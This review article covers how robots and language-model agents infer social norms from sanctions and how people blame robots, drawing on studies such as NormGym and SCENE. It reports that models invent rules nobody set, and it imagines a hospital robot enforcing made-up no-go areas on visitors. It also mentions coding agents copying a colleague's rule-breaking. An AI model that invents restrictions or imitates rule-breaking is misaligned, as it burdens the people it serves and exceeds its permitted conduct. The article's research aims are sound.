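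Tan and Ong compared these judgements with the predictions of several Bayesian models. Models in which both norms and personal desires influenced behaviour had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with people's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.46 for a model without desires. Casey may ask for the tray to be returned because there is a norm or because Casey likes tidy tables, and a learner that ignores desires will infer too many norms. In the tray story, a model with desires but no norms did nearly as well as the models with both, so the evidence for including norms comes mainly from the litter story.

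### How well it works

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method in a simulation in which agents travelled between 35 points on a map. Norms required them to visit or avoid certain points, sometimes only after visiting another point. The observer saw the agents' routes and any sanctions, then planned its own routes using the norms it rated most likely. The table compares its routes after 20 observations with those produced by Savarimuthu and colleagues' method and by Oren and Meneguzzi's method, which looks for steps that agents avoid. "Compliant" is the share of the observer's routes that obeyed the real norms, and "coverage" is the share of acceptable routes that it would still use.

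| Method | Compliant, 1% violations | Coverage, 1% violations | Compliant, 30% violations | Coverage, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65% | 96% | 67% | 85% |
| Searching events before sanctions | 45% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Looking for avoided steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The older methods inferred so many false norms that they ruled out nearly every acceptable route. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the real norms came from the same formal language as its list of candidate norms. Even with this advantage and unusually reliable sanctions, about a third of its routes broke a norm. The experiment set both p_obs and p_sanc at 99%, so 98% of violations drew a sanction.

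When violations were common, observing sanctions helped the observer avoid breaking norms but also led it to rule out more of the acceptable routes, possibly because it mistook some unrelated punishments for sanctions. This result doesn't match the paper's conclusion, which attributes better coverage to sanctions.

Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, also applied a version of the method to real data. They used 513,906 sequences of events between governments, which a computer had extracted from a year of news reports, and found 173 norms that explained the events better than assuming no norm existed. The highest-ranked norm was an obligation to consult the other country. Governments fulfilled it only 22.5% of the time, and about 1% of violations drew a sanction.

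This is probably not a norm. Governments consult each other often, so a rule that they should do so will improve predictions whether or not anyone demands consultation. The second-ranked candidate, that a government should consult any government that has consulted it, is more plausible under the definition of a norm used here. Compliance was about 50%, and around 2% of violations drew a sanction. A learner meant to find norms rather than habits should probably require some evidence of sanctions before accepting a rule, however well the rule predicts behaviour.

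Updating each rule separately can also make an agent overconfident when one sanction could have several causes. Suppose the visitor at 09:20 cut through the queue and also put a wet umbrella on the desk. Before seeing any evidence, the robot gives a norm against each act a 20% probability. If it updates the two norms separately, the reproach raises both to 88%, even though either norm alone would explain it. If the robot compares all four combinations (neither norm, one, the other, or both), each norm ends up at only about 56%. Comparing combinations is more accurate, but 68 possible rules have about 300 billion billion combinations, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents updated each rule separately.

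### A robot that learned about ownership

Real corrections often contain more information than a bare sanction. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019), a robot called Baxter starts to throw away a red object while clearing a table, and a man says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" From this one reprimand, the robot records that it must not throw away this object, that the object belongs to him, and that it must not throw away his things in general. It then leaves the other red objects alone because it guesses, from features such as their position and colour, that they are also his.

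The robot stores its rules in a simple logical form, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that it must not throw away anything that has an owner. It can learn such a rule from individual cases as follows:

1. When someone forbids an action on an object, the robot starts with the broadest possible rule, such as "never throw anything away".
2. It adds conditions until the rule still covers this object but covers as few as possible of the objects it may throw away.
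3. If a person later allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot finds the smallest exception that explains the permission and removes it from the rule.

When people state a rule outright, the robot may narrow it but never broadens it. Tan and colleagues reason that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only that the robot shouldn't touch it while they are using it, but almost never means that the robot shouldn't touch anybody's stuff.

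Once the robot knows a rule, it can reason backwards from an apparent violation to the facts. Someone who stops it from throwing away a mug has given it evidence that the mug has an owner:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) ÷ P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a 40% probability to the mug having an owner. It also has a rule against throwing away anything in the kitchen area, and assigns a 25% probability to the mug being in that area. The probability that a rule protects the mug is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%, so after the correction the probability that it has an owner rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73%.

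But the correction could also mean that the robot is missing a rule. Ideally, the robot would weigh both explanations, as Ana and Ben each did when they considered whether handstands were wrong and whether the attendant was fair. Tan and colleagues used a cruder method. If more than 10% of the corrections so far conflict with the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

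In simulation, the robot had to learn three rules about 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned 15 of the blocks, and the other five had no owner. The table shows how accurately the rules it learned predicted which actions were acceptable, averaged over 100 trials.

| Share of the correct permissions provided | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
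| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was acceptable would have scored 58.3%. In a more realistic test, the robot began clearing the blocks without knowing any rules and received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes when throwing blocks away, compared with 15 for a robot that couldn't learn.

In the main test of whether the robot could infer owners from corrections, its guesses were about 90% accurate with or without this inference. The experimenters had already told the robot who owned each object it received a permission for, so it had little left to infer. Tan and colleagues report that it inferred the right owners when they withheld this information, but they don't give figures.

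The robot learned only from corrections of its own behaviour, so it could not have learned from seeing a visitor reprimanded. It also accepted claims of ownership too readily. In the demonstration, a second man asks it to throw away an object that it believes belongs to the first. It refuses, but when the second man claims that the object is his alone, it throws the object away.

### Recent work on learning rules

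Much of the later work tries to stop agents from learning rules that nobody enforces. Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, extended Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method using records from a Russian vertigo clinic. Their agents had to pick out two real protocols, such as one requiring doctors to perform three particular tests, from a list that also contained invented rules. The agents tried rules out, adjusted their beliefs according to the results, and learned both protocols without becoming confident in any of the invented rules. However, the simulation rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalised them for violations, so they could largely identify the protocols from what were, in effect, firsthand sanctions.

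*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) takes a more cautious approach that uses no sanctions. The agent watches others who never violate norms. If they all do the same thing in a situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats anything it has never seen as forbidden. In a predictable world, an agent that learns this way never breaks a norm, even while it is still learning its task. An ordinary reinforcement learner in the same simulated supermarket could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

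However, the agent can't tell a norm from an efficient route. After watching 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets, it inferred an obligation to move in one particular direction from 278 of the 349 squares where it had a choice. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that some of these "obligations" may just be the best moves. The agent also found more sensible obligations, such as getting a basket and paying, by comparing what had changed between the places that two complete shopping trips had in common. Sanctions would help to separate norms from efficient moves, because people object when a shopper leaves without paying but not when she takes a detour.

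Language models can write rules in ordinary language. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave a newcomer to an online debate several ways to write such rules, including one that compared acceptable messages with messages that had led the others to stop sharing their reasoning. In one case, the real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the rule a model wrote also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits of individual members.

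### Rules that aren't on the list

The main limitation of Bayesian rule learning is that the learner can't infer a rule that isn't on its list of candidates. A missing rule has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. Worse, the learner may become very confident in the wrong rule.

Suppose people on the ward object to cutting through only when someone in the queue is attached to a drip, because the tube could get caught. The robot's list contains only "never cut through". It watches ten crossings past someone with a drip, three of which draw a reproach, and ten other crossings, which draw none. With the same figures as before, the robot becomes 95% sure that nobody may ever cut through. What it saw would be 32 times as likely under the rule about drips, but the robot can't consider that rule because it isn't on the list. If the robot then reviewed its log, it would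 mark ten acceptable crossings as violations.

A longer list helps, but lists grow quickly. If a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of ten features of a situation, such as whether anyone has a drip or whether it is night, there are 59,049 possible rules just about cutting through. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) uses a grammar that builds complicated rules out of simple parts, instead of listing rules in advance. Its method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, makes a random change to the current rule and usually keeps the change if the new rule fits the evidence better. It sometimes keeps a worse rule to avoid getting stuck. The method identified norms effectively in a simulated task with a robot arm. But a grammar can only combine the concepts its designer gave it, so if it has no term for a drip, the search can't find a rule that depends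 on one.

Language models have a much larger vocabulary. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using them to propose rules and estimate how likely each one is before the agent observes anything. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) similarly uses language models to write short programs that predict other agents' behaviour. It doesn't deal with sanctions, but a robot could use a language model to propose rules and the Bayesian calculation to test them against people's reactions. This might also have caught the mistake about "velmish", since a message without the word would have drawn no sanction.

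Some norms may be hard to write down as rules. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which can guide behaviour without people knowing it. Few people could say exactly how close to a stranger's bed is too close, or how this changes when the curtain around it is half drawn. For norms like these, a classifier trained on people's reactions may work better than a written rule.

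A robot can at least notice that a rule is missing. If "never cut through" were right, about three in ten crossings should draw a reproach, with or without a drip. Ten crossings in a row without a drip would then all go without a reproach only about 3% of the time. The robot couldn't learn the real rule from such a run, but it would have good reason to ask someone.

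## How well do language-model agents learn norms from sanctions?

Language models are trained on human writing, which contains a great deal about norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that nobody has to teach a cleaning robot built on a language model to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper. The model can already infer that the phone probably belongs to someone. This makes it hard to test whether such a robot can learn a norm from sanctions. If it goes round a queue after seeing someone told off for cutting through, it may have learned that norm from its training text instead.

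Li and colleagues got around this problem in NormGym by inventing arbitrary norms that no model could have read about.

### A café with invented norms

In NormGym, a language model controls a newcomer to a café laid out as a grid. The café holds six to ten agents, who belong to three groups with different shirt colours. At each step, the newcomer can move one square or wait. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms applies to everybody.

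| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right |

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. A red cross appears for one step on any agent that breaks it. Most of the other agents follow the norm, but at least one ignores it and takes the shortest route, so the newcomer has violations to observe. At each step, the model outputs its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for a violation, 5 for a collision and 0.1 for each step, so a single violation cancels out a completed task.

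In the tests that follow, the newcomer has to rely on its final guess and can't revise it. It plays three episodes in the café and three in a building it hasn't seen, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

The main measure, joint success, is the share of test episodes in which the newcomer completes both goals without violating a norm. A newcomer that gets its coffee but leaves by a forbidden door fails, as does one that breaks no norms because it never moves.

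### Results

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
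| Best person for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models were much better at following the norm than at working it out. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the task itself wasn't the main obstacle. Four small open-weight models had joint success rates between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

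Each model went through the learning phase only once per norm, and all the tests of that norm used its final guess. One unlucky guess could therefore cause failures in several episodes, so the differences within a family are less certain than the number of episodes suggests.

For the human figure of 88%, Li and colleagues counted only the best result for each norm, so it isn't people's usual success rate. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, or about four people per norm. If four people each had an independent 41% chance of solving a norm, at least one of them would solve it 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve most of these norms, which was its purpose, but an average person might do no better than Opus 5.

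Stronger models have come out since, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 was released at the start of September 2026, when Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that it matched Opus 5's accuracy on programming tasks at a lower price. By early December, no NormGym results for later models had appeared.

### Firsthand and observed sanctions

To find out what the models learned from, Li and colleagues scored how closely each written guess matched the real norm before and after different events. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. For the stronger models, most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. They kept breaking norms after that, but the extra sanctions barely improved their guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring, and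 people who checked a sample agreed with it about 70% of the time.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves within its view, and none was sanctioned. Every violation in NormGym is sanctioned, so a single unsanctioned move should have been enough to rule out the guess. The model revised its guess at step 96, when one of its own moves was penalized.

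A newcomer has good reason to learn more from its own sanctions than from those of others. If it acts on its best guess and still gets a red cross, it knows that the guess is wrong or incomplete, whereas a cross on someone else may be what it predicted. But this doesn't justify ignoring 173 counterexamples.

The experiment's memory system may also explain part of the gap. When the newcomer is sanctioned, its prompt includes a written notice. Its memory keeps a written record of the last ten steps, including its own sanctions, and up to five of its earlier sanctions. A sanction on another agent appears only in the picture, for one step. Unless the model mentions that sanction in its reasoning or its guess, it has no record of it at the next step. The memory does list where the other agents recently stood, so it is a weaker explanation for why the model learns so little from compliance.

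The human players could remember whatever they had seen, and they mostly reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations. Giving the models the same written record of everyone's sanctions would be a fairer test. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from their notes.

### Adding rules that don't exist

The stronger models also tended to infer too many norms. Opus 5 often ended the learning phase with four or more rules, although only one norm was in force. Of its rules, 43% had no basis in the real norm and 29% repeated the instructions, such as the one to avoid collisions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but also added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct.

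An unnecessary rule does no harm in the tests if the newcomer can still reach its goals. It would matter more on a hospital ward, where a robot that had invented several no-go areas might take twice as long to deliver medicine and might also start telling visitors to keep out of those areas.

Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only copying the other agents. On eight norms that it had solved perfectly, they gave all the other agents an additional, irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both prohibited leaving by a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses to mean that agents were queuing or giving way to each other.

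### Norms in group chats

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested language models as newcomers to simulated group chats. In one chat, students react to their exam results, and the group's hidden norm is to meet bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. The other members are language models instructed to follow the norm and to react when the newcomer breaks it. Six models each took part in 1,000 short chats.

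Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns of a sanction 84.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, and the four open-weight models between 57.6% and 71.9%. Across all the models, the rate was 80.4% after a direct complaint but only 61.4% after mocking imitation, so the models probably missed some of the irony. These figures measure how often a model acknowledged a sanction more than how much it learned from it, because an apology counted as backing down.

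The two leading models, Opus 4.7 and Gemini, also seemed to learn from others' compliance. The more often other members had demonstrated the norm before the model's first mistake, the smaller the share of its later actions that broke the norm (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24, respectively). Part of this may be an artefact, because if a norm is easy to pick up, a model will make its first mistake later, after more demonstrations, and will also make fewer mistakes afterwards. But this should have affected the open-weight models too, and their correlations were close to zero.

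This result is more encouraging than NormGym's, and there are at least two possible reasons. A chat's norms are more familiar than a rule about even-numbered turns. The chat also remains visible, so the model can reread what everybody did. Agents in other studies also used written information from their peers. Those in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) exchanged useful messages without being told to cooperate, and performed better as a result. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) describes coding agents that often copied a colleague's rule-breaking after seeing it accepted.

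A model's existing habits can also make it hard to tell whether it has learned a norm. Jacniacki and Bilski paired opposite norms, such as using first names in one group and formal titles in another. On average, the models followed the norm for informal address 99.3% of the time but the norm for formal address only 64.3% of the time. A model that follows an informal norm may therefore just be talking as it usually does.

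### Training models to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular task). They trained it on 33 of the norms, then tested each version of the model on three café episodes for each of the other 17, for a total of 51 episodes.

| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success in the café |
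|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 51 |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6%, 47.0% | 2 of 51 |
| Choose an action that complies | 26.0%, 55.7% | 1 of 51 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4%, 79.9% | 0 of 51 |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7%, 70.2% | 7 of 51 |

The model got much better at every task it practised, but this barely helped it learn a new norm in the café. After practising judging other agents' moves, for example, it judged about 80% of them correctly but didn't succeed in any café episode. Combined training worked best, but only by a few episodes. None of the training made the model much more responsive to other agents' sanctions or compliance. A larger model might respond differently.

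Learning norms is also easier in NormGym than on a real ward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its other agents follow scripts. The newcomer learns from its prompt that the group has a norm and that a red cross marks a violation. On a ward, it would have to work out that a raised eyebrow was a sanction, and what to make of the many violations that draw no reaction. The newcomer in NormGym also never has to decide whether to sanction anyone, whereas an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI systems should help to enforce norms as well as comply with them.

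### Predicting how people react

A model might interpret silence better if it could already predict how often people object. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 450 everyday violations, such as taking credit for a coworker's work. They asked 871 people what different observers would do and should do, then put the same questions to six language models. People expected reactions to depend heavily on how well the observer knew the offender.

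| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Relative or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models predicted more sanctions than people did. Some of the open-weight models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. The leading companies' models expected more inaction from strangers, but all the models predicted strangers' behaviour least accurately. The models differed even more from people on questions about what observers should do. There, the models tended to recommend confrontation instead of gossip, while people still preferred restraint.

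The participants were only predicting reactions, and Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If so, the models were even further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests. But the models were older than those in NormGym, and the participants were answering about American society.

This kind of error would distort what a robot learns on a ward, where most visitors are strangers to each other. As in the earlier calculation for the ward's log, a robot that expected too many reproaches would give too much weight to the two silences and dismiss the telling-off as bad temper. The robot should therefore start from the language model's estimate and correct it using what it observes.

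### Sanctions as remembered text

Sanctions affect a language model differently from a reinforcement learner. The model's parameters don't change while it is in the café, and a sanction reaches it only as words or a mark in a picture. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* bases a general account of norms on this kind of learning. The theory models people as if they, too, had a language model in their heads and decided what to do by completing a text:

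1. The person notices something about the situation.
2. This brings up relevant memories, which join the text.
3. The person adds answers to questions such as "What kind of situation is this?" and "What kind of person am I?"
4. The likeliest continuation describes what such a person would do next, and the person does it.
5. The whole episode goes into memory.

Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably eat the banana. She will remember the rule again whenever she sees an apple, whereas a friend's request to save him this one would affect only this choice.

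In this theory, a sanction is information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. If c is the context, s is the sanction, and p is the probability of an action, then s counts as a sanction against a′ and in favour of a when:

without the sanction: p(a′ | c) > p(a | c)

with the sanction: p(a′ | c, s) < p(a | c, s)

For example, a visitor in a hurry might be 70% likely to cut through the queue rather than go round it. After he sees someone told off for cutting through, that likelihood might fall to 20%. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow, because a frown that lowered the likelihood only to 60% wouldn't count. The theory's separate definition of sensitivity to sanctions is looser and requires only that remembering the sanction makes the action less likely.

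The theory easily explains how people learn from sanctions on others. "Someone cut through and got told off" is the same kind of memory whether or not the person remembering it was the offender. In basic reinforcement learning, by contrast, a penalty affects only the agent that receives it. This leads to the conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms, mainly by observing sanctions.

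NormGym's newcomers learned more from their own sanctions than from others', which seems to contradict this conjecture. But a sanction can work as a memory only if it is retained, and NormGym's written record kept only the newcomer's own. The theory would predict roughly this gap from such a record. The 173 ignored moves are harder to reconcile with the theory, because it also predicts that people will be guided by what they have seen others do.

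NormGym also offers a rough comparison with learning from sanctions as rewards. Li and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learner for each norm, for a million steps instead of 200. The better of two designs reached 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% in new buildings. It reached 98.3% of its goals in the café when trained without penalties for violations and collisions, but only 16.0% with them. In the tests, it waited on about 55% of its steps and never tried to move in a fifth of the episodes, so the penalties mostly seem to have taught it to stay put. The comparison is uneven because the language models had already been trained on large amounts of text, while the reinforcement learner had no prior training.

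An agent that learns from text can learn a norm from a false report as well as from a real sanction. The theory includes gossip because people learn norms from it. But if a visitor falsely tells a robot that nurses always scold anyone who uses the lift, the robot may start avoiding the lift even though nobody minds. The robot should therefore remember where each report came from and whether it saw the sanction itself.

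On the ward, a memory like NormGym's would soon lose the entries for 09:00, 09:10 and 09:20, because none of them records a sanction against the robot.

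## When do people blame robots in shared spaces?

Nobody in the ward's log objects to the robot. People may not mind a robot cutting through the queue, or they may mind but not think of a robot as something to tell off. In that case, they might grumble to each other, complain to a nurse or do nothing. The robot can still learn from sanctions on visitors, but unless people also sanction the robot itself, it will struggle to find out whether they hold it to the same norms.

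### From a broken norm to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out a path model of how people arrive at blame. People ask a series of questions, often without noticing, and each answer determines what they ask next:

1. Did the event break a norm?
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it?
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, did the agent have good reasons? The better the reasons, the less the blame.
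5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

If people find no agent at the second step, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. For example, a motorist who finds a fallen branch on his car has nobody to blame until he learns that the council ignored three warnings about the tree.

A robot can escape blame at any of these steps. Some visitors may think that queues are for people and not be offended when a robot passes through one. Others may see the robot as equipment and blame the hospital or the manufacturer instead. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, call this choice among several causes "cause selection" and consider it a critical first step in establishing liability.

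Onlookers also have to guess the robot's intentions from how it moves. If it stops, turns towards the gap in the queue and speeds up, it will seem to have meant to cut through, but not if it swerves into the gap to avoid a wheelchair. A box marked "blood" on its tray would look like a good reason to cut through, so people would probably let it pass even if the box were empty. If a wheel jams and the robot rolls into the queue, onlookers have to decide whether it could have stopped. Most people can't tell what its sensors detected, so they may find it easier to blame a technician who skipped an inspection.

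The theory also distinguishes blaming an agent from judging that an act is wrong. People can call an act wrong without giving a reason, but others expect them to justify blame. A visitor who mutters "that thing shouldn't come through here" disapproves of the act without necessarily blaming the robot. By the definition used here, the remark is still a sanction, and the robot could learn as much from it as from a reproach. The robot can learn from people's disapproval whether or not they hold it responsible, but only if they express that disapproval where it can detect it.

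People who blame a robot may not say so. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, write that people tend to criticise someone publicly once they think they have enough justification, though their role or a fear of retaliation may stop them. In experiments from their laboratory, participants objected to harsh criticism of mild violations but were more tolerant of criticism that was too mild. Someone who isn't sure what the robot could have done therefore risks less by staying quiet. But few people fear retaliation from a delivery robot, so they may be quicker to shout at it than at a stranger.

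Voiklis and Malle also report that people distinguish between acts of criticism, such as chiding and lashing out, mainly by their intensity and by whether they are directed at the offender or at others. A robot is likely to miss criticism directed at others. If two visitors complain about the robot only to each other, it will record another crossing as having drawn no criticism.

### Blame in written stories

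Most experiments on blaming robots use vignettes, which are short stories that participants read and judge. Dawtry and Callan (2023) used them in *Hazardous machinery* to test whether the word "robot" changes people's judgments. In their first experiment, 145 people read about accidents in various settings. In one story, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving a metal rod when the rod impales a factory worker's shoulder. The two versions were otherwise identical.

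On a seven-point scale, people blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines. The difference was 0.35 points in a second experiment with 143 people. Participants also thought the robots had more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control, and this statistically accounted for about half of the extra blame. They thought robots and machines were almost equally incapable of feeling anything, so perceived feelings don't explain the difference.

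The blame score in these two experiments was the average of three ratings, including one of whether the robot or machine had caused the accident. Part of the difference may therefore reflect judgments of causation, the second step in the path model, rather than responsibility. A third experiment left that rating out. Its 282 participants read about a military robot that opened fire during a raid, and a civilian girl who then died of her wounds. One group was told that the robot had advanced sensors and needed little supervision, and the other that it was a simpler robot.

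| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | Simpler robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Robot's operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The more sophisticated robot received more blame, but this didn't significantly reduce the blame on either human. Participants also seemed less sure what it means to blame a robot. Their ratings of moral responsibility and blameworthiness correlated at 0.79 for the officer and 0.80 for the operator, but only 0.44 for the robot.

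*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found more equal treatment of humans and machines. In three studies with 628 people, a human and a machine acted independently in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, and each could follow or break a norm. In the first two studies, people blamed either one more if it broke the norm, and the size of the increase didn't depend on whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one of them, the less they blamed the other.

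This seems to conflict with Dawtry and Callan's finding that people blame humans much more than robots, but the humans in their stories were in charge of the robot. The stories also left it unclear whether the robot had done anything wrong. Perhaps people look for a supervisor to blame when they know only that a robot was involved in an accident, but judge the robot more like a person when they know it broke a norm while acting on its own.

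When a human and a machine share control, people appear to blame the human more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarises a study of nearly 5,000 people in which a human and an automated car shared the driving and both made mistakes that led to an accident. Participants put more of the blame on the human.

Autonomy can also have a larger effect than in Dawtry and Callan's experiments. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites experiments by Caleb Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed environmental factors, and an autonomous one almost as much as a human. It also cites a study that found the opposite, that people assigned more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency, so the effect of perceived agency is not settled.

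If the label does affect blame, it will distort what a robot learns. Suppose the hospital puts an "autonomous" sticker on its delivery robot and visitors begin to complain about the robot slightly more. A learner that counted complaints would infer that the ward had become stricter about queues, although only the sticker had changed.

Vignettes also remove most of the obstacles that would keep people on a ward from blaming a robot. Participants know what happened and have time to think, and a researcher asks them directly how much blame the robot deserves. Their answers show how people would judge a robot if asked, but not how often a visitor in a queue would say anything to it.

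### A confession on screen and in person

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a small humanoid robot confessed a questionable decision to participants. It said that it had seen a runaway train with four miners on board. It could have flipped a switch to divert the train, killing one other miner, but had done nothing, and the four died. The researchers chose this decision because earlier work had found that people expect robots to save the larger number. For half the participants, the robot also lowered its head and said that it felt guilty and ashamed.

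In the first two studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot in online videos. In the third, 106 people in the Netherlands sat alone with it in a laboratory while experimenters controlled it from another room. Lee and colleagues conclude that people online were willing to punish the robot but not to blame it, and that people in the laboratory were unwilling to do either. The average ratings from the online studies, on a scale from 1 to 7, don't support the conclusion about people online.

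| Online participants | Blame for the deaths | Punishment for the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.13 | 2.64 |
| Dutch | 2.59 | 2.18 |

The conclusion comes from statistical models that tested whether the robot's perceived ability to think and feel predicted how much blame or punishment people thought it deserved. These perceptions predicted punishment but not blame in the online video study, and predicted neither in the laboratory. This result doesn't show whether people in the laboratory were less willing to blame or punish the robot, and the paper doesn't report their average ratings.

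It is also unclear how perceived feelings affect punishment. The paper suggests that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel. But in a further analysis of the American data, people who saw more feeling in the robot thought it deserved more punishment.

The groups also disagreed about what the robot should have done. About 35% of the Americans and 25% of the Dutch online participants said they would have flipped the switch, compared with 67% in the laboratory. In the American study, those who would have flipped it rated the robot's blame at 3.01 on average, compared with 2.18 among those who wouldn't. This fits the first step of the path model, since people have less reason to blame the robot if they think it chose correctly. The groups' different answers about the switch also mean that the laboratory study differed from the online studies in more than the robot's physical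 presence.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have held back in the laboratory because they weren't anonymous and had met the experimenters. If so, people might also hold back on a busy ward. But even in the laboratory, the robot was only telling a story about strangers and hadn't done anything to the people judging it.

### Robots that cheat, swear and come too close

In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had a robot misbehave directly towards participants. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot, which a hidden experimenter controlled. The first two times the robot lost between rounds 11 and 20, it did one of four things, depending on the participant's group: it changed its hand to the winning gesture and announced that it had won, swore, insulted the participant's play, or harmlessly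 stretched its hand.

People visibly showed emotion more often in response to each of the three violations than to the stretch, but how much they talked varied by violation. The table shows the share of a participant's words during the game that were spoken in the two unusual rounds.

| What the robot did | Average share of words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35.5% |
| Insulted the participant | 15.1% |
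| Swore | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

Someone who talked equally in every round would have spoken 6.7% of their words in those two rounds. Cheating clearly prompted more talk than swearing or stretching. It also prompted more talk than insults, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The swearing and insults often amused people, but cheating drew more anger, confusion and surprise. A robot that treated laughter as approval would learn to insult people. To avoid this, it would need to know that people can laugh at a remark they would not want a hospital robot to repeat to a patient.

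Participants who had seen the robot cheat were also more likely to describe it as an agent with intentions than those who had only seen it stretch. Dawtry and Callan's explanation is that people blame a robot because they see it as an agent, but here a violation seems to have made them see it as one. A few blatant violations might therefore draw more reproaches than the robot's everyday behaviour would suggest. However, Yasuda and colleagues didn't measure blame, and some of the extra words may have been questions or jokes.

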